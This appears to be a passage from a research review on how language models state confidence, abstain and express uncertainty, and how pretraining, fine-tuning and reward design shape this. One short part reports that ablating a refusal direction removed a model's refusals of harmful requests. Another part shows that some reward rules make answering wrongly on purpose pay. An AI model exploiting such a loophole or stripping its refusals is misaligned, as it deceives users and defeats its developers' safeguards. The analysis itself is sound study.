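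This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name might be familiar enough to suppress the default. A model can also be wrong about a familiar subject. The forum post reports that Gemma 2 2B, working in Arabic, confidently predicted Dubai as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

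Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as evidence that mechanisms exist in particular contexts, and say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied a model that had already been trained as an assistant. A base model has little reason to decline by default, since in most documents a question is not followed by a refusal. The tendency to decline therefore more likely comes from post-training, but only a comparison with the base model could confirm this.

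### Abstention and refusal of harmful requests

A model may begin with "I'm sorry" both when it declines because it lacks a fact and when it declines because a request is harmful. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much these two kinds of refusal have in common. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real person's private number, and two similar requests that the model should answer.

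In each of six models, subtracting the average hidden state for the answerable prompts from that for the matching declined ones gave one direction for abstention and another for refusing harmful requests. Their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, so the two share a large component. They diverged mainly in the last layers, where the difference between them favored words about availability and uncertainty for abstention, and words about law and privacy for harmful requests.

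A probe trained to recognise harmful requests correctly classified 80% to 86% of the prompts in the abstention pairs, but a probe trained on abstention correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the prompts in the harmful-request pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Findings about one kind of refusal therefore may not apply to the other.

Du and colleagues also looked for a direction for refusing harmful requests and found that post-training had changed it. Removing the tuned Llama model's own direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, however, a direction from the base model affected whether the chat model declined questions about unknown names, so the change in the refusal direction does not show that post-training also creates the signal for abstention.

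The two results would fit together if models learn to recognise unfamiliar names during pretraining and learn a general way of declining to answer during post-training. But Son and colleagues cannot confirm this, because all six of their models, including those they call "base", had already been instruction-tuned. They also kept only prompts on which every model behaved as intended, so their results may not apply to doubtful cases. In ordinary use, models often abstain on questions about real facts they have stored poorly, which may be harder to recognise than an invented person.

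### Whether a signal in the base model settles its expression

It is tempting to conclude that, if a base model contains a signal of uncertainty, pretraining must determine how the tuned model expresses uncertainty. A simple model of stated confidence shows why this does not follow:

$$\text{stated confidence} = b + k\,s$$

Here $s$ is an internal estimate of accuracy between 0 and 1, $b$ is a default level and $k$ measures how closely the stated number follows the estimate. Suppose a base model and its tuned version have the same $s$, and $k$ is zero in both. If $b$ is 0.5 in the base model and 0.9 in the tuned one, stated confidence rises from 50% to 90%. Probes would find the same estimate in both models, and a vector that raises stated confidence in one could do so in the other. Neither result would show that post-training had changed stated confidence.

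Proskurina and colleagues' results for Llama on grade-school science questions followed this pattern. Miao and Ungar's figures are less useful for comparing defaults, because the base Llama model without steering averaged 48.5% on MMLU in one of their experiments and 18.7% in another.

Miao and Ungar call the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy a failure to read out information the model already has. In the formula, $s$ exists but $k$ is too small. This explanation fits their evidence but does not show which training stage is responsible. The base models had the same problem, so post-training cannot be its only cause. Pretraining may never have linked the model's internal estimate to the confidence it states, and post-training may have raised the default stated confidence without creating that link.

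A model also needs to match its words to the strength of its evidence. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this with controlled stories and found that models' choice of uncertainty expressions was limited and not robust. Even with an internal estimate of its accuracy, a model would express uncertainty poorly if it could not reliably choose between words such as "probably" and "possibly".

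The transfer results are still evidence against a strong version of the expression claim, in which post-training creates the means of expressing uncertainty from nothing. Some similarity is expected because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights, but the harmful-request direction shows that transfer is not automatic. Post-training evidently left the directions for stated confidence and unfamiliar names in a form the tuned models could use.

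A training experiment could test how much post-training depends on these signals. Researchers could remove the unknown-name direction from a base model, prevent it from returning, and then give that model and an untouched copy the same post-training. If both learned to decline the same questions, the signal from pretraining would not have been necessary. If the altered model declined at random or answered everything, that would show post-training had relied on a distinction learned earlier. Researchers could also train two untouched copies to state different levels of confidence, which would show how far post-training can change expressed confidence when the original signals are the same.

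## Tracing stated confidence back to training data

Pretraining data contains many expressions of confidence. Forum users write that they are "pretty sure", scientists report 95% confidence intervals, and newspapers quote people who are 100% certain. Models may therefore learn the language of confidence partly from pretraining. Miao and Ungar successfully steered tuned models with directions from base models, which also suggests this. If so, post-training has a smaller role than the expression claim implies, because it mostly selects among habits the model already has.

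### Hedges and certainty in training text

Developers of commercial models rarely release their pretraining data, so Ulmer and colleagues used public samples of similar text: 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 research papers and 500 books. Expressions of confidence varied widely with the kind of text. The number 100 was especially common in news articles, which often quote people claiming absolute certainty, while 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in research papers. A model trained on such text could learn to match its stated confidence to the kind of writing rather than to its chance of being right.

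The researchers then asked six commercial models questions from MMLU and compared the models' wording with the samples. Expressions that were common in the samples also tended to be common in the answers. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.33 and 0.53 for words and phrases, and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages. This is weak evidence that the models learned their wording from such text. The list of expressions includes "will", "should", "could" and "fact", which are common in almost any English text, so two unrelated texts would also show some correlation.

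A role-play test is more suggestive. Ulmer and colleagues gave the same models 250 trivia questions to answer in various roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. People also hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, and the models could have learned this from pretraining text. But the prompt told the citizen to make a good impression, so the models may have been following instructions.

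Ulmer and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets used in post-training. They found more expressions of certainty than of doubt in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. Ambiguous expressions were the largest group in every dataset except Aya, which makes the imbalance hard to interpret.

The exception matters because the OLMo2 models were post-trained with the Tülu 3 recipe (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Tan and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.300 after supervised fine-tuning, so a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even when its tuning data does not favour words of certainty. Counting such words also misses unhedged statements, which readers take as certain.

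### How hedges in a prompt changed GPT-3's answers

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), an early study, suggested that base models associate hedges with correct answers. It added 50 different phrases to questions for the original GPT-3, a base model. For example, the prompt might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" for the model to complete.

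Phrases expressing certainty made the model less accurate than phrases expressing doubt, with average accuracy of 40% compared with 47% over four sets of questions. The worst phrases presupposed that the answer was true. "We realize it's" led to 14% accuracy on questions about capital cities, while many other phrases led to a perfect score. How common a phrase was did not explain the results.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the pretraining corpus The Pile. In its posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, they found that expressions of certainty were more common in questions, and hedges in answers. A hedge could therefore have signalled to GPT-3 that a helpful answer was coming. Their counts per million words give less support to this explanation when "I know" has its own row:

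| Expressions | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, such as "I think" and "it could be" | 222 | 436 |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| Six other expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure" | 34 | 35 |

Without "I know", expressions of certainty were about equally common in questions and answers. People asking for help may write "I know" mainly to explain what they already understand. The count also left out "We realize it's", the phrase with the largest effect. The difference in hedges remains, but it could reflect politeness as much as doubt. In a sample the researchers read by hand, people often used "I think" to soften a correction or an instruction.

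Of 100 examples of "100%" from these posts, only three expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Such text would provide little basis for a model to associate "100%" with correct answers. Consistent with this, accuracy usually dropped when Zhou and colleagues changed "90%" in a prompt to "100%".

The study also bears on the independence claim, because the position of a hedge affected accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used examples to teach GPT-3 to add its own expressions of confidence. Its accuracy on 100 trivia questions was 78% without any such expression, 80% with a hedge after the answer, and 59% with a hedge before it. Claims of certainty before the answer gave 67%, better than hedges in the same position and the reverse of the study's main result. The model predicts its answer from all the text before it, including any expression of confidence.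 Developers who want to change only the tone may do better to have the model answer first.

GPT-3 is now several generations old, and the effect was smaller in later models. The advantage of hedges over phrases such as "undoubtedly" was 7.6 percentage points in the original GPT-3, 5.3 in a later version trained to follow instructions, and 2.9 in GPT-4. These models differed in much more than their tuning, so this decline does not show that post-training weakened the effect.

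### Searching the training data for influential examples

Word counts cannot show which training texts affect a particular statement of confidence. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to find those texts with a method called TracVC. They applied it to 11 tuned models and checkpoints, mostly from the open OLMo families, using almost 5,000 questions from five datasets.

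The model first gives an answer $a$ to a question $q$. It then receives a confidence request $p$, which is a prompt for the probability that $a$ is correct, and writes its stated confidence $c$ as a number between 0 and 1.

Next, a search engine looks for training examples that share words with these pieces. One search uses the question and answer, and might return an encyclopedia entry on Thomas Jefferson. Another uses the confidence request and the stated number, and might return a passage about probabilities. TracVC searches the pretraining and post-training data separately and keeps the ten best matches from each search.

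The method then estimates how much each example $d$ influenced the model. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla\ell$, shows how a small change in the model's weights would alter its loss on a text. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also make the other more likely. TracVC measures this with cosine similarity:

$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d)\cdot\nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)}{\lVert\nabla \ell(d)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)\rVert}$$

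Finally, TracVC compares every example related to the content with every example related to confidence, which makes 100 pairs for each question and each source of data. The content-over-confidence ratio is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the content example scores higher}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence example scores higher}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that texts about the question's subject usually score higher. Xia and colleagues regard this as better, because a model's confidence that Jefferson was the third president should depend on what it learned about presidents. These are the ratios for the three finished OLMo models over all five datasets:

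| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

The content example scored higher in about 44% of pairs for OLMo2-13B, compared with 59% for OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, such as words that express certainty. They tested only one model larger than 8 billion parameters, so they cannot tell whether the difference comes from size or from something particular to that model.

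The highest-scoring examples often came from pretraining. Xia and colleagues report that for OLMo2-13B and OLMo-7B, more than half of these were pretraining texts related to confidence. For OLMo2-7B, the largest share was related to content. But they also write that post-training data was more influential for OLMo-7B, which is hard to reconcile with a majority from pretraining. The pretraining corpus is also far larger, so a search for the ten best matches is more likely to find close ones there.

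Later training with DPO or reinforcement learning raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and for a Llama model with Tülu 3 post-training, but not for the two OLMo2 models. The ratio generally stayed on the same side of 1 throughout, which Xia and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining may determine whether it falls above or below 1. But their earliest checkpoints had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which could have moved the ratio across 1. To check this, they would need to measure the ratio in the base models.

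### Problems with the measure

A search based on shared words can miss relevant texts that use different terms and return irrelevant ones that happen to contain the word "confidence". The gradient comparison may have the same bias. Xia and colleagues calculate gradients only for the input embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token as it enters the model. They point out that these gradients carry information from all the higher layers because they pass through them. But if the model uses a separate table to produce its output, a token's row in the input table gets a gradient only when that token occurs in the text. Two texts with no tokens in common would then have a similarity of zero, even if their subjects were closely related.

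The pretraining search used an existing index of one corpus, Dolma v1.7, for every OLMo model. If the OLMo2 models were trained on a different mixture, some of the supposedly influential examples may never have been in their training data.

Different summaries of the same scores also give different results. More than half of OLMo-7B's top examples were related to confidence, yet its ratio was above 1, meaning that content examples scored higher in more of the pairs. For OLMo2-13B, content examples had the higher average score, but confidence examples scored higher in more of the pairs. This can happen when a few content examples score very highly. Suppose three content examples score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and three confidence examples score 0.2 each. The content examples have the higher average, 0.23 against 0.20, but score higher in only three of the nine pairs, for a ratio of 0.5. Xia and colleagues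 chose the ratio because it limits the effect of extreme scores, but the most influential texts may be the ones that matter.

The most serious doubt is about what the ratio measures. As a check, Xia and colleagues removed the stated confidence $c$ and repeated the calculation. The ratio went from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B, from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B and from 1.16 to 1.17 for OLMo-7B. They conclude that the method is robust to variations in the confidence a model reports.

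The result could also arise because the stated confidence is such a small part of the text. It is a single number after a question, an answer and a request of about 20 words. If the loss covers all of that text, the number contributes little to the gradient, and the ratio mostly reflects how closely the training examples resemble the question and the request. The ratio would then hardly change if the stated confidence were removed, so it could not explain why the model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.5.

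It may still show which texts prepare a model to handle a request for confidence, and that would be worth knowing. To isolate the number itself, researchers could use the gradient of

$$\log P(0.9 \mid q,a,p) - \log P(0.5 \mid q,a,p)$$

Both terms include the question and the request, so subtracting one from the other isolates the model's preference for one number over the other. Training examples that match this gradient would be better candidates for the source of the model's overconfidence. Researchers would then have to remove those examples and retrain the model to check, because influence scores for single examples sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. As it stands, TracVC provides only weak evidence that pretraining shapes stated confidence.

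### Teaching uncertainty during pretraining

A more direct approach is to change pretraining and see whether the model expresses uncertainty differently. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a special token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabulary of existing base models, then continued pretraining with a modified loss that rewards the token when the model's prediction is wrong.

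Under the new loss, part of the target moves from the next token in the text to the "I don't know" token. The share that moves is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{P(\text{correct token})}{P(\text{most likely token})}\right)$$

Suppose a text says that the third president was Jefferson, but the model gives "Monroe" a probability of 0.5 and "Jefferson" 0.2. Then $\lambda$ is 0.3, so the target is 70% "Jefferson" and 30% "I don't know". If "Jefferson" were already the most likely token, $\lambda$ would be zero, and an extra penalty would discourage the model from using the new "I don't know" token.

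This addresses a basic limit of ordinary pretraining text, in which "I don't know" reflects what the writer knew. Here the training signal depends on the model's own errors and requires no labeled data. The signal is crude, though, because a model that expects "big" where the text has "large" is trained toward "I don't know" just as strongly as one that names the wrong president. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the loss to tokens such as names.

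They trained Mistral-7B in this way on about a billion tokens from The Pile. As a control, they trained another copy on the same text with the ordinary loss. The tests turned factual questions into sentences for the model to complete:

| Measure | Original model | Same text, ordinary loss | Same text, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, correct among questions attempted | 52.0% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
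| TriviaQA, correct among all questions | 52.0% | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| PopQA, correct among questions attempted | 35.5% | 35.2% | 78.1% |
| PopQA, correct among all questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | 20.5% |

The control shows that the change came from the loss function, not from the additional training text. On TriviaQA, the model declined to answer about 28% of the questions without lowering its overall share of correct answers. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, it declined about 74% and lost over two-fifths of the correct answers it would otherwise have given. The model may still have stored some of those facts, since the test did not force it to answer. But a manual review of 200 failures found that in 9% the original model was right and the new one was not, so some of its answers had also changed.

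The new loss had only a modest advantage over a method that needs no training. Cohen and colleagues also sampled several answers from the original model and counted it as abstaining unless more than half agreed in meaning. On PopQA, 68.7% of the answers it attempted were correct, and it got 20.4% of all questions right. The original model's answer distribution therefore already contained much of the information needed to decide when to abstain, and the new training let the model express it in a single attempt. Training with the new loss failed for the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because it became unstable.

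These results count against a strict version of the expression claim, because the models learned to signal uncertainty from next-token training on ordinary text, without any instruction data. But Cohen and colleagues started from finished base models, leaving training from scratch to future work because of its cost, and they tested the models without turning them into assistants. Later post-training might weaken this behaviour, particularly since hedged answers tend to score lower in preference data.

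No published study appears to have varied pretraining text and tuning data together. Researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the hedges removed, then tune one copy of each on cautious instruction data and another on assertive data. If post-training alone determines how sure a model sounds, the two pretrained models should sound equally sure after the same tuning. Researchers would need to remove the hedges carefully, because deleting whole sentences that contain them would also delete facts. Deleting only the hedges would turn "it may have been Jefferson" into a flat claim, and the model might then give doubtful answers a higher probability.

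## Training a model to express uncertainty differently

If post-training controls how sure a model sounds, developers should be able to change that without changing the model's answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct test of this so far. Its method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), trains a model on its own sampled answers with a hedge added to each. The hedge depends only on how well the answer agrees with the model's other samples, so the training data contains no information about which answers are true.

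### Adding hedges to a model's own answers

The researchers sampled ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each answer, a separate model estimated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. The researchers then converted that share into words using a fixed table from a review of how people interpret expressions of uncertainty. For example, 0.2 to 0.3 became "unlikely", 0.55 to 0.7 became "likely", and above 0.9 became "certain".

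Suppose a model names Jefferson as the third president in seven samples and Monroe in three. Each Jefferson answer agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, and each Monroe answer with two of the other nine, or 22%. The training data would contain "It is likely that Thomas Jefferson was the third president" seven times and "It is unlikely that James Monroe was the third president" three times, so the names would appear in the same proportions as in the samples and only the wording around them would change.

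Eikema and colleagues added the hedges either by having another language model work them into the sentence or by using a template to add a short sentence, such as "It is likely", after the original answer. They applied both methods to two OLMo2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, starting from checkpoints that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the answers to stay put. If a model trains on unedited samples of its own, the updates cancel out on average:

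$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. When the hedge comes after an unedited answer, only the hedge produces a net change at the start of training. But the same weights produce both, so learning the hedges could still shift the answers. The researchers also balanced the training data across ten levels of confidence. If that meant keeping a larger share of the Monroe answers than of the Jefferson answers, the proportions in the training data would no longer match those in the model's own answers.

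The table shows faithfulness on 932 other PopQA questions, using the version of the score on which a model that always answers decisively gets 0.5:

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before FUT, plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Before FUT, prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| After FUT, hedge woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| After FUT, hedge added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

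FUT with hedges woven into the answers improved all three models far more than prompting did. OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, although its training questions came only from PopQA. A different set of hedges gave 0.80 on PopQA, so the improvement did not depend on the particular phrases.

A model can score highly without giving useful replies. The 13-billion-parameter model described 34% of its PopQA answers as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". These words match the low agreement among its samples, but "It is impossible that Monroe was the third president" sounds like a denial, not a guess. "I don't know, but it may have been Monroe" would make it much clearer to the user that the model is guessing.

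### Whether the answers moved

Eikema and colleagues checked the answers in two ways. The first was accuracy, which they measured by looking for a correct answer anywhere in the reply. These are the results for OLMo2 13B:

| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before FUT, plain prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Before FUT, prompt asking for hedges | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
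| After FUT, hedge woven in | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| After FUT, hedge added at the end | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Accuracy fell in every case, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the plain prompt. The largest drop amounts to about 34 of 932 questions. These drops are small compared with the gains in faithfulness.

The second check looked at the whole answer distribution. The researchers drew 20 responses per PopQA question from the 13-billion-parameter model before and after FUT, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the total variation distance:

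$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|\pi_x(k) - \pi'_x(k)\bigr|$$

Here $\pi_x$ and $\pi'_x$ are the answer distributions before and after training. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If Jefferson's share fell from 70% to 60% and Monroe's rose from 30% to 40%, the distance would be 0.1. Two sets of samples from an unchanged model differ by chance, so the researchers used that difference as a baseline. The distances after FUT were close to the baseline. When the hedge came at the end, they were also smaller than the shift caused by asking the original model to hedge.

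This is good evidence that FUT did not change the answers much, but the test could miss a moderate shift on questions where the model is least sure. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 20 answers, two sets of 20 samples will have a distance of about 0.5 even when nothing has changed. The grouping also added noise. On ten questions that the researchers also grouped by hand, agreement between the two groupings was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

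FUT therefore supports, as a good approximation, the half of the independence claim that says post-training can greatly change how a model expresses uncertainty while only slightly changing its answers. It also supports a weaker form of the expression claim, since a few hours of fine-tuning changed how the models hedged. It can't show whether the models' original hedging came from pretraining or from the earlier fine-tuning.

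Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, argue that FUT's simple templates produce repetitive language and limit how well the method generalises. They first train a model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches the agreement among its samples. A second language model then rewrites the response with suitable hedges. The rewriting step doesn't retrain the first model, so developers can adjust the style for different users without altering that model's answer distribution.

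The first stage does train the model, and its reward includes correctness so that accuracy does not fall. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by

$$2 - (\text{predicted faithfulness} - \text{measured faithfulness})^2$$

A perfect prediction doubles that part, and one that is off by 0.5 multiplies it by 1.75. Liu and colleagues report that the full method preserved accuracy across ten tasks.

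### Learning confidence from right and wrong answers

FUT teaches a model to report its own answer distribution, so it doesn't fix answers that are consistently wrong. Earlier work used correct answers to teach calibration instead. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using the model's average accuracy on similar questions as the target.

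Group averages are a blunt target. If a model answers 60% of questions about presidents correctly, it would learn to state 60% for both George Washington and Millard Fillmore. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by training on whether each individual answer was right. The model answers a question and then gives a confidence from 0 to 100. If $w_i$ is the probability it assigns to the number $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

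$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might state. Ordinary next-token training toward a target of 67 would penalise "66" and "5" equally if they had the same probability, but this loss depends on how far each number is from the outcome. If the model is right on two-thirds of a set of questions it cannot tell apart, always stating 90% gives an expected loss of 0.277, while always stating 67% gives 0.222, the lowest available.

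Li and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.190 to 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.372 to 0.174 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.430 to 0.355 for Qwen2.5-7B. These are reductions of about 79%, 53%, and 17%. The effect of the training may depend on how each model had been tuned before.

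ConfTuner changes a model's estimates of its own reliability as well as how it expresses uncertainty, because training on right and wrong outcomes can help it predict which kinds of questions it tends to miss. This makes ConfTuner more useful than FUT against confident mistakes, but less suited to testing the effect of changing expression alone.

### How preference tuning can teach overconfidence

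Preference tuning can push stated confidence the other way. Raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes, and a reward model can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Reward models commonly learn from comparisons by fitting

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for two responses. Suppose two replies both name Jefferson, and raters choose the unhedged one 60% of the time. The reward model then gives that reply an extra $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Under the earlier reweighting formula with $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of leaving out the hedge by about 58. A model that hedged half its replies before training would hedge fewer than 2% of them afterwards, although two in five raters preferred the hedge. With $\beta = 1$, it would still hedge 40%.

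One remedy is to include stated confidence scores in the reward model's training, a method by Leng and colleagues that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The reward model can then learn to score a wrong answer higher when it is stated with 30% confidence than when it is stated with 95%.

But models also become overconfident when no person judges their tone. Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Afterwards, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.37, the score it would get at that accuracy by stating 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

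Calibration error can hide this. On HotpotQA, the training task, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 during the same training, because accuracy rose from 39.7% toward the confidence the model already stated. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A developer who tested only on HotpotQA would conclude that correctness rewards had improved calibration.

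### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

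$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The first term, $p^2$, increases with the chance that the answer is right. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability honestly.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. The Brier penalty alone can be avoided by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. A logarithmic score creates a similar problem even when right answers earn an extra point:

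| Answer | RLCR | Brier penalty only | One point plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% likely to be right, stated as 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Certain to be wrong, stated as 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the last two rules, a model that has a 60% chance of being right earns a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions for avoiding such loopholes. A simple check on any rule that rewards honest reports is whether a right answer always earns more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence $q$. With RLCR, the difference is $2q$, which is never negative. With the log score, it is $1 + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is negative when confidence is below about 27%.

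In the HotpotQA experiment, the calibration term cost almost no accuracy:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Each HotpotQA prompt included eight paragraphs, but some prompts lacked the information needed to answer. The model could learn to lower its confidence when the evidence was missing, which is easier than judging its own memory. ECE remained at 0.21 on the six other datasets, which included trivia questions without supporting paragraphs, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that could not all be right.

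RLCR also asks the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, but this reasoning was not the main cause of the improvement. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when prompted to reason in the same way.

Teaching a model to express uncertainty can make its answers less accurate. In a separate experiment on math, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 500 solutions with written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR. The resulting model had the best calibration, but its accuracy on datasets outside math fell to 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the base model and 50.9% for RLCR alone. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned. If so, the loss of accuracy came from the examples used to teach the new format rather than from the reward for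 honest confidence.

### Whether better calibration costs accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B trained on math problems with RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while a model trained only for correctness scored 40.0%.

Their theory considers an overconfident model whose confident responses are more often right. The most direct way to reduce its average confidence is to make confident responses less likely, but this also makes right answers less likely. This conflict between lowering confidence and staying accurate arises in the steps of training, so it is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best final policy. A model could avoid the conflict by giving the same answer with a lower confidence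 number.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, trains the two parts of a response separately. Correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and calibration affects only the tokens that state the confidence. The target confidence is a weighted average of the model's success rate on the question and the result of that particular response, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With equal weights and a 60% success rate, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one.

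These are the averages over five math benchmarks:

| Training | How confidence was measured | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness reward only | Stated number | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The figures only partly support the claim that RLCR reduces accuracy. When both models had to state a number, RLCR was only 0.9 points behind ordinary training, the same gap that Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA. Much of the difference from 60.4% may come from asking for a number. DCPO avoided the loss, but accuracy fell to 57.3% when the researchers removed the separation between the two parts.

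DCPO's reward also has a weakness: it penalises the absolute rather than the squared distance from the target. In the example above, a model that could not tell its right responses from its wrong ones should state a confidence of 0.6, but the absolute penalty is lowest at 0.8 because more than half the targets have that value. The method therefore depends on the model having some idea of which responses are right.

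A rerun later in 2026 found no accuracy cost for either method. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on math and tested it on eight math datasets and eight others, including trivia sets such as TriviaQA and PopQA. The table includes their own method, CalibSFT:

| Training | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
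|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

Models trained with RLCR and DCPO were both slightly more accurate than models trained for correctness alone, so any conflict between the two goals seems to depend on the details of training. But equal accuracy is weaker evidence than Eikema and colleagues' comparison of answer distributions, because two models can each get 65% of questions right and still give different answers to many of them.

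### Why old habits of confidence persist

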